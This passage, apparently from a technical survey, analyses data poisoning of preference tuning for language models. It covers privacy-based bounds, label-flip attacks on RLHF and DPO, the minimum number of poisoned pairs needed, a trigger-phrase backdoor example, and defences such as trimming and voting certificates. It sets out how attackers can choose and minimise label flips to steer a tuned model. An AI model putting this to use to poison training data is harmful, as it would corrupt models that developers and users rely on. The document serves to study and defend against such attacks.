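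Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned the group property into a theorem about attackers. They give the attacker a cost, which can be any non-negative measure of how far the trained model is from the one the attacker wants. If J(D) is the average cost on clean data and D̃ is a version with at most k changes, then

J(D̃) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(D).

The proof is short. The average of a non-negative quantity is the area under the curve that gives its probability of exceeding each level. Privacy prevents each of those probabilities from falling by more than a factor of e^(kε), so the area cannot fall by more than that either. It follows that an attacker who wants to divide the cost by τ (here just a number, not the KL weight) must change at least

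k ≥ (1/ε) ln τ

records, rounded up. A tenfold cut takes at least 3 changes at ε = 1, at least 24 at ε = 0.1, and at least 1 at ε = 8. These are minimum numbers, and a real attack may need many more.

The strength of the theorem's guarantee depends on the choice of cost. Suppose a backdoor works 0.1% of the time on clean data and ε is 1. If the cost is the backdoor's failure rate, it starts at 99.9%, and the theorem guarantees only that it stays above about 5% after three changes. Ma and colleagues also prove a version for negative costs, or gains, which can grow by a factor of at most e^(kε) after k changes. That version caps the same backdoor's success rate at about 2% after three changes.

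### What δ allows

With δ above zero, an outcome that was impossible on clean data can become possible, and the attacker's cost can reach zero. For a cost between 0 and 1, Ma and colleagues prove that

J(D̃) ≥ e^(−kε) · (J(D) + a) − a, where a = δ/(e^ε − 1).

With ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and a clean cost of 1, this floor reaches zero at 13 changes. This loses little protection, because the floor without δ would be about two in a million.

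A larger δ is more dangerous. For example, a procedure that trains on only one of n records, chosen at random, satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, yet an attacker who controls 1% of the records has a 1% chance of controlling the model completely. A useful δ therefore has to be much smaller than 1/n.

### Attacks on private learners

Ma and colleagues tested how close an attack could come to their bound. Their attacker knows the training data, the learner and the distribution of the noise, but not the specific noise the learner draws. They attacked two standard kinds of private learner, one that adds noise to the training objective and one that adds it to the finished parameters. The attack selects records and changes their features and, in regression, their numerical labels to lower the attacker's average loss.

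On 317 synthetic points with ε = 0.1, the attacker tried to make a logistic model fit labels the attacker had chosen. The average loss on those labels was 0.49 after ten changes and 0.32 after the attacker had changed every point. On medical data from 310 patients, also at ε = 0.1, the attack made the model lean towards classifying a cluster of ten abnormal cases as normal. On data for 1,598 wines at ε = 1, changing 100 records, or 6.3%, substantially raised the predicted quality of a poor wine. The attacks worked better as ε rose from 0.1 to 0.5.

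All of these results fell well short of what the theorem permits. For 317 changes at ε = 0.1, it allows the cost to fall by a factor of more than 10¹³. Ma and colleagues conclude that privacy seems to protect better than the theory predicts, and suggest that either the bound does not account for how the particular learner works or their attack was too weak. The synthetic case somewhat supports the first explanation. An attacker who controls every point does not have to guess which ones matter, yet the loss stayed at 0.32, plausibly because the learner's quadratic penalty keeps its parameters small on any data. These experiments are only indirect evidence about label flips in preference tuning, because they involve small convex models and the attacks on classifiers did not change the labels.

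### Labels, pairs and annotators

Which attackers a guarantee covers depends on what counts as one record. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) protects only the preference label, on the grounds that prompts and answers often come from public sources or from a model. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) protects the whole pair, because a prompt can contain sensitive details such as a user's diagnosis. A developer could also protect everything one annotator contributes.

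| What may differ between D and D′ | Cap on one label flip | Cap on one injected pair | Cap on an annotator with m pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label | e^ε | None | e^(mε), if they only flip labels |
| One whole pair | e^ε | e^ε | e^(mε) |
| All of one annotator's pairs | e^ε | e^ε | e^ε |

Annotator privacy fits a malicious annotator best, because it counts all of one person's labels as a single change. The group property can extend label or pair privacy to an annotator, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of labels or pairs grows. At ε = 1 per pair, the multiplier for the 36 pairs in one dishonest InstructGPT ranking is about 4 × 10¹⁵. To get ε = 1 for an annotator who labels 1,000 pairs, each pair would need ε = 0.001.

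Direct annotator privacy is also hard to provide when there are few annotators. InstructGPT, for example, used about 40 contractors. If each of them has little influence on a procedure, it cannot learn much from all of them together. Jiang and colleagues mention earlier work on user-level privacy for RLHF, but leave extending their own DPO method in this way to future research.

### Randomised response

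The simplest way to make labels private is to flip some of them at random. Stanley Warner proposed this technique, called randomised response, in 1965 for surveys that ask embarrassing questions. Each label keeps its value with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and flips otherwise. At ε = 1, about 73% of labels keep their value and 27% flip. The two probabilities differ by a factor of e^ε, so each label is ε-differentially private. Post-processing preserves this guarantee, so it also covers any model trained on the randomised labels, including a deep network.

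Training on the noisy labels as if they were real biases the model towards indifference, but the developer knows the flip rate and can correct for it. Write a label as 1 if the annotator prefers the first answer and 0 otherwise. If z is the label after randomisation, the corrected value is

c · (z − 1/(e^ε + 1)), where c = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1).

At ε = 1, c is 2.16, and the corrected value is 1.58 when z = 1 and −0.58 when z = 0. An honest label of 1 produces 1.58 about 73% of the time and −0.58 about 27%, so its average corrected value is exactly 1.

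The correction removes the bias but increases the random error. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025) show in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* that randomised response reduces the effective number of labels by a factor of 1/c². They also prove a matching lower bound on the error for any method that randomises each label before the learner receives it, so a better algorithm cannot avoid this loss.

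| ε | Labels that keep their value | Correction factor c | Effective size of 100,000 labels | Changes needed for a tenfold cut in the attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 20.0 | 250 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 4.08 | 6,000 | 5 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.16 | 21,400 | 3 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 1.0007 | 99,900 | 1 |

At ε = 0.1, the noise leaves the developer with only 250 labels' worth of information, and 24 flips could be enough to make the guarantee meaningless. The noise does the most damage on rare topics. On the small prompt whose 20 labels split 15 to 5, randomised response at ε = 1 reverses the majority about 8% of the time, even without an attacker.

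### Corruption before and after the noise

A corrupted label does more harm if the attacker changes it after randomisation. If an attacker flips a label from 1 to 0 before randomisation, its corrected value falls by 1 on average. If the attacker instead flips the randomised label from 1 to 0, the corrected value falls from 1.58 to −0.58, a change of 2.16. The correction multiplies every label by c to make up for noise, but the attacker's label has had no noise added to it.

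The effect is the same if the developer skips the correction. For the prompt with 1,000 comparisons split 600 to 400, randomisation at ε = 1 shrinks the split to about 546 to 454. An attacker needs about 100 flips to erase the lead if they flip labels before randomisation, but only about 46 if they flip them afterwards.

The order also determines whether the privacy guarantee covers the attack. The definition limits the effect of changes to the input of the randomised procedure, so the group property does not cap the effect of altering labels after they are randomised. Under local privacy, annotators randomise their own labels before sending them. This protects honest annotators from the developer, but a dishonest one can skip the randomisation and send any label. If the developer instead collects unrandomised labels and adds the noise, a dishonest annotator can alter only the input, which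 the guarantee covers.

Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, worked out what the order does to RLHF and DPO. They assume linear rewards or log-linear policies, and an adversary who inspects the data and then sets a share α of the labels. If the data cover every direction in feature space, the error in the fitted parameters is at most a constant times

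α/(γξ) + c · √(ln(1/p)/n)/(γξ)

when corruption comes first, except with probability p. When corruption comes after the noise, α becomes cα. The number ξ measures how well the data cover the least-covered direction, and γ shrinks as the allowed range of rewards widens.

The second term is ordinary sampling error, which vanishes as n grows. The corruption term does not vanish, because an adversary who picks the labels creates a bias that more data cannot average away. Zhou and colleagues find that the error from random flips at a known rate shrinks as 1/√n, because the correction removes the bias they cause.

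The bound is loose at the scale of a language model. With features of length at most 1, ξ cannot exceed one over the number of features. For 4,096 features and parameters of length at most 1, 1/(γξ) is at least 20,800. Two such parameter vectors are never more than 2 apart, so even if the unspecified constant is one, the bound rules nothing out unless α is below about 0.01%. Without the coverage assumption, the corruption term depends on √α instead of α, which is larger when α is small.

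Zhou and colleagues prove only upper bounds, so the extra factor of c could come from their proof rather than from the problem itself. They believe the factor is unavoidable when the data have good coverage, because it is known to be unavoidable in simpler problems such as estimating a mean. Without good coverage, they suspect that √c would be enough. The arithmetic for a single label supports the conclusion that the later attack is stronger, whatever the exact factor is for a whole model.

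They also ran a small experiment with GPT2-large and 1,697 synthetic pairs about financial choices, with 10% of the labels flipped by corruption. At ε = 1, the tuned model's answers beat the starting model's 69.6% of the time when corruption came first and 65.4% when it came second. At ε = 0.5, the figures were 64.4% and 58.6%. The difference at ε = 1 is smaller than the standard deviation of about 5 points across five runs. Later flips also simply leave more wrong labels in the data, about 34% against 31% at ε = 1. The flips were random, and an adversary who chose which labels to flip could do more damage in either order.

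### What private tuning costs

The usual way to protect whole pairs is differentially private SGD. It limits each example's gradient to a fixed maximum length and adds Gaussian noise to the sum to mask any single example's effect. The noise affects every parameter, which is a serious drawback in a model with billions of them. Jiang and colleagues applied the method to DPO on a model with 3 billion parameters. Even with a weak privacy guarantee of ε = 16, accuracy on held-out pairs was 55%, compared with 64% without privacy, and training took six times as long.

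Flipping a label changes the DPO gradient only along the vector v, which the pair's text fixes, so PrivDPO randomises only the number that multiplies v. Standard DPO multiplies −βv by ψ, the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong ordering of the two answers. PrivDPO replaces ψ with ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1) with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), and otherwise with ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1). The average is still ψ. In practice, the developer only has to multiply each pair's loss by a random weight.

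Zhou and colleagues' corrected loss gives the same two gradients, with the same probabilities, for a randomised label. Jiang and colleagues' randomised-response baseline lacks this correction, which explains much of PrivDPO's advantage over it. PrivDPO adds its noise during training, so a dishonest annotator can act only before the noise is added. The stated ε holds for one pass through the data, and each further pass adds another ε.

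Cho and Sun protect whole pairs more efficiently by training less of the model privately. They use private SGD to fit only a linear reward on top of a frozen 2-billion-parameter language model. The system then draws several answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward. Post-processing preserves differential privacy, so the chosen answer is as private as the reward model.

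| Method | What it protects | ε | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivDPO, 3 billion parameters | Label | 0.5 | 59.4% | 64.8% |
| PrivDPO, 3 billion parameters | Label | 1 | 63.6% | 64.8% |
| Private SGD on DPO, 3 billion parameters | Whole pair | 16 | 55% | 64% |
| Cho and Sun's linear reward model | Whole pair | 0.5 | 58.9% | – |
| Cho and Sun's linear reward model | Whole pair | 2 | 59.7% | – |
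| Private DPO in Cho and Sun's comparison | Whole pair | 0.5 to 2 | 52% | – |

All the results use Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, but the models and test sets differ, so the rows from the two papers are not directly comparable. Cho and Sun's comparison has no non-private baseline. Their accuracy hardly rises with ε, which suggests the frozen features limit accuracy more than the noise does. PrivDPO also works on larger models, reaching 65.2% at ε = 0.5 with 32 billion parameters.

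Accuracy understates some of the loss in answer quality from the added noise. At ε = 0.5, a judge model chose PrivDPO's answers over ordinary DPO's 48.7% of the time for one 3-billion-parameter model, but only 40.2% for a slightly smaller model from another family.

These privacy levels are strong by the field's standards, but they give a useful cap for only a few corrupted pairs. Cho and Sun train on 32,000 pairs. At ε = 0.5, the cap on an outcome with a clean probability of 1% reaches 90% after nine changed pairs and exceeds 100% after ten, which is 0.03% of the data.

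Their way of choosing answers also gives a cap that does not depend on ε. The system returns only answers that the reference policy produced. If the reference policy gives a harmful answer 0.1% of the time and the system draws 32 candidates, at least one candidate is harmful at most 3.2% of the time. No number of corrupted labels can raise the rate of harmful answers above that, provided the attacker has not also corrupted the reference policy. Tuning the policy's parameters against the same reward model would remove this protection.

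Neither paper tests its method against poisoning. Jiang and colleagues ran an attack, but its purpose was to infer training labels from the tuned model. With ordinary DPO, the attacker had an advantage of 9.8 percentage points on training pairs, after subtracting what could be inferred without the model having been trained on them. PrivDPO at ε = 0.5 reduced that advantage to almost zero. This is evidence of privacy and shows that individual labels leave little trace, but an attacker who plants labels can coordinate many of them. Zhou and colleagues' experiment with randomly flipped labels is closer to a poisoning test.

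### Certificates from private training and from voting

Private training can also certify a particular decision. Suppose a private reward model prefers answer A to answer B in a share q of training runs, with q above one half. After k changes, B's share is at most e^(kε)(1 − q), so A keeps its majority as long as

k < (1/ε) · ln[1/(2(1 − q))].

If A wins 99% of runs, the verdict is safe from 3 changes at ε = 1 and from 39 at ε = 0.1. The definition of privacy is symmetric, so the developer can measure q on data that may already be corrupt. The certificate then shows that clean data within k changes of that data would have given the same majority. Estimating q takes many training runs, which is practical for a linear reward model but not for a large network.

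Voting gives a certificate without added noise. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2021), Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi split the training data into disjoint parts by a fixed rule, train a separate model on each part and combine the models' predictions by vote. One corrupted example can affect only the model whose part contains it. They certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted examples on handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs. A variant for label flips trains every model on all the images but only its own part of the labels. It certified at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images against more than 300 flips.

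The same idea applies to preferences. Suppose 100 reward models, each trained on a separate 1,000 of 100,000 pairs, vote 80 to 20 for answer A over answer B. One label flip can switch at most one vote, so 29 flips leave A ahead, 51 to 49. Replacing an honest pair with an injected one may affect two models, the one that loses the old pair and the one that receives the new one, so the certificate covers only 14 replacements.

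This certificate is well suited to backdoors because the developer can compute it for each prompt as it arrives, without knowing the trigger, and treat narrow votes with suspicion. It also weakens in proportion to k rather than exponentially, and it holds with certainty rather than on average over training runs. But covering k flips takes at least 2k + 1 models, even when they all agree. A developer would need more than 2,000 models, each trained on about 50 pairs, to certify a verdict against 1,000 flips in 100,000 pairs.

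Extending the certificate from single verdicts to a tuned policy is harder. If tuning used only these votes and each were certified against k flips, the attack would not change the final policy, given the same random seed. But tuning uses many comparisons, and a single close vote can make the runs with and without the attack diverge. Choosing among a fixed set of candidate answers, as Cho and Sun do, avoids this problem because each choice can have its own certificate.

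No published work appears to apply either kind of certificate to reward models. The closest method is an earlier one, described by Jiang and colleagues, that aligns models while keeping preferences private. It builds on PATE, which trains models on disjoint data and uses their noisy votes to label examples for another model. Jiang and colleagues object that the method's several training stages make it hard to scale, and that it uses part of the data for fine-tuning without any privacy protection.

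## Theorems that count the label flips an attacker needs

Uniform stability and differential privacy limit the effect of corrupted data whatever the attacker's goal. A newer group of theorems bounds the number of corrupted pairs an attacker needs to make training produce a specific target policy. A lower bound on this number is a guarantee for the developer, because no attack with fewer pairs can succeed. An upper bound shows only that some attack of that size works, and a much smaller one may work too.

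### Adding pairs to impose a policy

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) counts the pairs an attacker must add to a clean dataset. The attacker knows the data and the training procedure, does not change the clean pairs, and can write two answers with any feature difference it chooses. Rewards are linear and policies are log-linear. The loss is a sum over pairs rather than an average, so a penalty of λ = 100 on 100,000 pairs is as strong as 0.001 in the averaged loss of the earlier sections.

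Suppose the attacker wants a linear reward model to end up with parameters ω†. An injected pair with feature difference v has a margin of u = ω† · v under that model. The pair's pull on the parameters, multiplied by ω† as an inner product, is u/(1 + e^u). This never exceeds 0.278, which it reaches when u is about 1.28. A pair with a smaller margin has little bearing on the target direction. With a larger margin, the target model already fits the pair so well that its gradient almost vanishes. For training to stop at ω†, the injected pairs have to cancel the gradient G of the clean loss there, so the attacker needs at least

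(ω† · G)/0.278

pairs. With no clean data, G is just the gradient of the penalty, λω†, and about λ‖ω†‖²/0.278 identical pairs are enough.

For a clean dataset of n pairs, Nika and colleagues give an upper bound for RLHF with a KL penalty. When each example is a single prompt and answer, it is

(λ‖ω†‖² + 2n‖ω†‖)/0.278.

The bound grows with n because the proof covers the case where the gradients of all n clean pairs oppose the target, each with length up to 2. Because it is an upper bound, it doesn't rule out a successful attack with fewer pairs, although Yang and colleagues cite it as showing that an attacker needs to add pairs in proportion to the size of the clean dataset.

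The upper bound can be far larger than the number of pairs an attacker needs, as an example with a trigger phrase shows. Suppose no clean pair shares any features with the trigger, and λ is 1. The attacker wants a harmful answer to lead a harmless one by 4 in reward on triggered prompts, where the two answers' features have length 1 and point in opposite directions. The clean pairs don't counteract this change, so the attacker has to overcome only the penalty. That takes 15 injected pairs, whether the clean dataset has a thousand pairs or a million. For 100,000 clean pairs, the upper bound is more than 1.4 million. If the developer instead fixes the penalty on the average loss, λ grows with n, and so does the number of injected pairs needed.

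DPO also has a lower bound on the number of pairs an attacker must inject. The ceiling of 0.278 applies to every pair, clean or injected, so holding the policy at distance D from the reference against the penalty takes at least λD²/0.278 pairs in total. In the attacker's best case, all n clean pairs help, so the bound is that total minus n, with an allowance for slightly missing the target. With 100,000 clean pairs and λ = 100, the bound is zero for every target within about 17 of the reference. At that distance, an answer's probability can have changed by a factor of more than 10¹⁴. For a target at distance 20, the bound is about 44,000 injected pairs.

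Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes less vulnerable than RLHF as the attacker's target policy moves away from the reference policy. If both methods use the same features, the reward parameters that produce a policy are β times as long as the policy's displacement from the reference. With no clean data, β = 0.1 and equal λ, an attacker therefore has to inject 100 times as many pairs against DPO as against RLHF. The stability caps differed in the same way, and the difference disappears if the developer makes the reward model's penalty 100 times stronger.

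With clean data the conclusion is weaker, because the theorem compares a lower bound for DPO with an upper bound for RLHF. For 100,000 clean pairs, λ = 100 and β = 0.1, DPO's lower bound exceeds RLHF's upper bound only for targets at a distance of more than 200 from the reference. Reaching such a target would take about 15 million pairs. The paper has no experiments that could show which method is more vulnerable in practice.

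### What one label flip does

For an attacker who can only flip labels, Yang and colleagues start from the identity behind the stability cap: in log-linear DPO, a flip adds the same vector βv to the gradient whatever the current parameters are, where v is the pair's feature difference. Since σ(m) = e^m · σ(−m), a flip raises the loss on its pair by exactly the margin,

m = βv · (θ − θ₀),

which is linear in θ and so has the same gradient everywhere.

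The stability cap used only the length of this vector, but an attacker can also exploit its direction. Flipping several labels adds β(Σv) · (θ − θ₀) to the summed loss, which tilts the loss surface without changing its curvature. Two sets of flips therefore produce the same policy if the feature differences of their flipped pairs have the same sum.

For a linear reward model, the identity holds with v in place of βv. For a neural network, the shift is β times the difference between the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, and this difference varies with the parameters. An attacker can still choose flips that cancel the gradient at a target, but the loss may have other minima, and training may end at one of those instead.

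### How many flips a target requires

To make training end at θ†, the flips have to cancel the gradient g of the clean summed loss at θ†. Each flip contributes a vector of length at most 2β, so the attacker needs at least

‖g‖/(2β)

flips. If the remaining gradient may have length up to ε, the bound becomes (‖g‖ − ε)/(2β).

Yang and colleagues point out that a smaller β weakens each flip. But it weakens each honest label by the same factor, so for a fixed target, β largely cancels out of the number of flips needed. The exception is the penalty's contribution to g, which does not shrink with β and so requires more flips as β falls.

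This gradient bound uses the actual dataset, which can make it stronger than the uniform cap. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 pairs compare answers A and B on one topic and share no features with the rest. The two answers' features have length 1 and point in opposite directions, and the reference policy gives them equal probability. Honest labels favour A by 6,000 to 4,000. With β = 0.1 and an averaged penalty of 0.001, the clean policy gives A a probability of 88%. To reduce this to 50%, an attacker must move the parameters a distance of 1. The uniform cap implies that this takes at least 500 flips. The gradient bound gives 1,000, and 1,000 flips are enough. The difference comes from the curvature that the honest labels add.

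The bound is exact here because every flip pushes in the same direction. When the flip vectors point in different directions they partly cancel, and the true number is higher. Finding out exactly whether some set of flips reaches a target is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently for every large dataset. Yang and colleagues instead give two conditions that are easier to check. Either one certifies that no set of K flips can bring the gradient at the target within ε of zero:

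‖g‖ − ε > √K · ‖V‖, or

(‖g‖ − ε)² > B²(K + μK(K − 1)).

V is the matrix whose columns are the flip vectors, and its spectral norm ‖V‖ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. B is the length of the longest flip vector. The coherence μ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two flip vectors. If all the flip vectors were at right angles to each other, μ would be zero and K flips could add up to a length of at most B√K. If any two were parallel, μ would be one and the limit would be BK, as in the simple bound.

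Real data are closer to the parallel case. In a random sample of 401 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit discussions, μ was 0.81. The coherence condition then limits the combined effect of ten flips to 9.1B, barely below the simple limit of 10B. In a subset chosen to have less similar pairs, μ was 0.26 and the limit was 5.8B. Two nearly identical pairs in a large dataset are enough to push μ close to one. The spectral condition is less sensitive to a single near-duplicate, but it helps only when K is large. With 100,000 pairs, 768 features and flip vectors of equal length, it cannot improve on the simple limit for fewer than about 130 flips.

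The experiments on this dataset tested whether an attacker can find the right flips, not how many flips a harmful target requires. Yang and colleagues represented the answers with fixed features from a small language model. They selected seven of 50 pairs at random, a poisoning rate of 14%, and defined the target as the policy that flipping those seven would produce. This guaranteed that a successful attack existed, but nothing made the target harmful. Their search recovered all seven flips. The total absolute difference in probability was 0.224 between the attacked and clean policies, and 0.012 between the attacked policy and the target.

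The features also violated the theorem's assumption that their length is at most 1. At β = 1, the longest flip vector had length 3.47, compared with the theorem's limit of 2. Dividing by 2β would overstate the number of flips required on these data by up to 74%. A developer can avoid this error by dividing by the longest measured length instead.

A more basic limitation is that each certificate covers one target policy, while many policies may satisfy an attacker. In the example with 10,000 comparisons, an attacker who only wants to reduce A's probability to 60% needs about 800 flips instead of 1,000. To certify that a harmful answer stays rare, the developer would have to rule out every policy that makes it common, including those that also differ from the clean policy in ways the attacker does not care about. The certificates do not cover all of these policies at once.

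### The cheapest set of flips

Many sets of flips can produce the same policy, so an attacker with one successful set can look for a smaller one. Kusaka and colleagues turned this search into a convex optimisation problem by letting the attacker change the probability of each label instead of flipping it outright. For pair i, let pᵢ be the honest probability that the annotator prefers the first answer and vᵢ the feature difference between the answers. If the original attack changes these probabilities by aᵢ, the cheapest equivalent attack uses changes cᵢ that

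minimise Σ|cᵢ|, subject to Σcᵢvᵢ = Σaᵢvᵢ and 0 ≤ pᵢ + cᵢ ≤ 1.

The equality keeps the slope of the loss the same, so the fitted reward is unchanged. The inequalities keep every probability between 0 and 1. The version with whole flips is NP-hard, but allowing fractional changes makes this a linear programme that standard software can solve.

The bounds on the minimum number of flips come from a projection. An attack is a list of n numbers, one for each preference pair, but the fitted reward depends only on d totals, one for each feature. Part of the list cancels out in those totals, and the projection removes that part. The minimum number of flips is at least the sum of the squares of the remaining numbers, divided by the largest absolute value among them.

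The upper bound is the sum of the projected numbers' absolute values, provided the projected attack keeps every probability between 0 and 1. If it does not, the general formula mixes the projected attack with the original one. When the original attack consists of whole flips, the mixture is the original attack, so the theorem does not guarantee that fewer flips would suffice. In synthetic tests, the projected sum was still a good upper estimate of the total label change needed whenever it was below the original attack's total. It was three to four times the lower bound.

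An attacker needs fewer label flips when there are many pairs and few features, because there are many ways to reach a few totals. One flip on a pair with a long feature difference can replace two flips on pairs with shorter differences if it moves a total by the same amount. A rough calculation for random features and randomly placed flips suggests that these reductions begin when the number of pairs, n, exceeds about 0.6d divided by the poisoning rate, where d is the number of features. At a rate of 10%, that is about six pairs per feature. In the synthetic tests, reductions appeared from about five pairs per feature.

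Kusaka and colleagues also prove that adding features to a fixed set never reduces the number of label flips needed to reach a given reward function. This does not make large models safe from narrow attacks, because the theorem applies to attackers who must match one reward function everywhere, not to those who care only about a single trigger. Extra features can also separate the triggered prompts from the honest data that would otherwise counteract the attack.

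To test the method on language models, they started from an existing attack that flips 5% of the labels to make the tuned model write longer answers. They used the linear programme to reduce the number of flips, then ran DPO on the whole model.

| Dataset and pairs | Model and features | Flips saved | Increase in answer length, original attack | Increase with fewer flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, 73,907 | Phi-3.5-mini, 3,072 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
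| PKU-SafeRLHF, 73,907 | Llama-2-7b, 4,096 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, 73,907 | Llama-2-13b, 5,120 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF, 160,800 | Phi-3.5-mini, 3,072 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF, 160,800 | Llama-2-7b, 4,096 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, 160,800 | Llama-2-13b, 5,120 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |

The savings in flips grew with the number of pairs per feature, as the theory predicts. The programme saved no flips on a third dataset, whose 3,820 pairs were close to the number of features in the models. On HH-RLHF, the smaller attacks were also weaker. Using 30% fewer flips halved the effect on Phi-3.5-mini. The effect on the two Llama models fell by about a fifth, though the original attack's results varied so much between runs that this may be chance. Some of the apparent saving could therefore have come from attacking less.

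The theorem assumes that the victim minimises the expected loss exactly, but real data usually contain one label per pair, so the attacker must round each fractional change to a flip or no flip. When the honest labels are certain, an optimal solution of a linear programme with d equality constraints needs at most d fractional changes, so rounding matters less as n grows. In the synthetic tests with one label per pair, rounding changed the model's predicted preferences by as little as 10% of the attack's own effect when the dataset was large enough.

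The theorem also assumes fixed features, but DPO on the whole model changes them. Kusaka and colleagues show that if the network is flexible enough, the attacker may have to match only one total, the one for the target reward itself. The lower bound on flips can then become very small. But this result guarantees only that the target is one of the best fits to the corrupted data, not that training will find it, so an attack of that size may not work. They consider the result probably too pessimistic as an estimate of how many flips a real attack needs.

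### Removing the pairs whose flips matter most

A developer can also use the flip identity. The length β‖v‖ measures how far flipping a pair's label would shift the gradient. A flip reverses v but does not change its length, so the developer can compute this score before training without knowing which labels are wrong. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* proposes removing the K pairs with the highest scores, where K is an upper limit on the number of flips. A softer version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight the higher they score.

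The paper proves that for log-linear policies, after any number of training steps,

distance from the clean parameters ≤ (clean bias + surviving attack)/curvature.

The clean bias is how much removing the pairs would change the average gradient if no labels had been flipped, and it is at most 4βK/n. The surviving attack is at most Kδ/(n − K), where δ is the highest score among the remaining pairs. The curvature term is a lower bound on the curvature of the trimmed loss within the region where training stays. A quadratic penalty increases both the curvature and the bias. The bound holds even if the attacker knows the defence, as long as the attacker flips at most K labels.

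The formula does not show that trimming is better than doing nothing. Without a defence, K flips can shift the average gradient by at most the sum of the K highest scores divided by n. The paper's general bound on the clean bias includes that same amount, because discarding influential honest pairs can be as harmful as flipping some of them. The actual clean bias may be much smaller, but the developer cannot measure it without clean labels. If all the scores are equal, trimming increases the shift an attacker can cause. With K at 30% of the data, the maximum shift rises from 0.30 to 0.43 times the common score, because the same number of flips acts on fewer pairs. Trimming can help only if a minority of pairs have much higher scores than the others.

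The main experiments, which include the 160,000-pair run compared earlier with the uniform cap, used Stanford Human Preferences and 384 fixed features. They flipped 30% of the labels, which the paper describes as a severe stress test. The random attack chose pairs uniformly at random, and the largest-impact attack chose the pairs with the highest scores. The targeted attack aimed for a policy as far from the reference as the clean policy but in the opposite direction. The results are KL divergences from the clean DPO policy, averaged over 5,000 held-out prompts with 100 candidate answers each.

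| Method | No attack | Random flips | Largest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimmed DPO | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trimmed DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| DPO corrected for random flips | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Trimming cut the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018 under the largest-impact attack. This attack is the best case for the defence because the attacker and developer rank the pairs by the same score, so trimming removes every flipped pair. The remaining 0.018 is the divergence that the same trimming causes on clean data.

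Against targeted flips, trimming removed only 42% of the flipped pairs and also discarded many honest ones. Without a penalty, trimming made the policy worse. With a penalty, it reduced the divergence from 0.1296 to 0.1176, or by 9%. Removing the same number of pairs at random gave a divergence about 0.009 higher than removing the high-scoring ones, so the scores identify some of the harmful flips. But the penalty provided most of the protection, reducing the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130 on its own. It also moves the policy by 0.069 when there is no attack.

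That drawback matters most when the attacker controls few labels. In smaller runs with 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets, targeted flips of 5% of the labels moved the undefended policy by 0.010 to 0.015. The penalised methods, with or without trimming, ended up 0.023 to 0.039 from the clean policy, further than the attack moved the undefended one. At 10% the results were mixed. At 20% the penalised methods were clearly better than plain DPO, although on HH-RLHF trimming added nothing to the penalty. The 5% attacks also fell well short of their goal, leaving about two-thirds of the target gradient uncancelled. A less ambitious target might have suited so few flips better.

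The developer also has to choose K without knowing how many labels are wrong. The guarantee no longer applies if K is too low, and the developer discards honest data if it is too high. With 20% of the labels flipped, the paper tested values of K from zero to 32% of the data. With the penalty, the policy stayed closer to the clean one than plain DPO did at every setting. Without the penalty, the divergence generally grew with K, from 0.074 to 0.089 on Stanford Human Preferences. A real developer would not have a clean policy to compare with, and choosing K by that comparison does not reveal the number of flips either. In 21 of 36 cases, the best K was below the true 20%, so the guarantee did not cover it.

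A preliminary test replaced the log-linear policy with a network of eight hidden units on 32 fixed features. At 30% targeted flips, the divergence was 0.213 for plain DPO, 0.141 with the penalty, and 0.115 with both the penalty and trimming. Trimming alone raised it to 0.297. The scores change during training in a network, and recalculating them every 500 steps lowered the best result from 0.115 to 0.106. The pattern matches the log-linear results, but the network is tiny and no theorem covers it. Attacks on full language models also change the features, which this test kept fixed.

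### Corrections designed for random errors

The last row of the table shows a correction that Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024 for labels that flip at random with a known probability q. It replaces the loss ℓ(m) with

[(1 − q)ℓ(m) − qℓ(−m)]/(1 − 2q).

Like the correction for randomised response, this removes the bias that random flips cause. In the experiment with 30% random flips, the correction gave the lowest divergence of any method tested, 0.010, about a quarter of plain DPO's.

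Against chosen flips, the correction did worse than no defence. The divergence under the targeted attack rose from 0.289 to 1.079. As with labels corrupted after randomisation, the correction magnifies the false labels too. By the flip identity, one flip changes the corrected loss by m/(1 − 2q) instead of m, which is 2.5 times as much at q = 0.3. Targeted flips also all push the same way, so they don't cancel one another as random flips mostly do.

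A method for handling changes in the population of annotators had the lowest divergence under the targeted attack, 0.103. Its divergence hardly varied across the four scenarios, ranging from 0.096 with no attack to 0.103. This suggests that it resists corrupted labels largely by responding less to labels in general.

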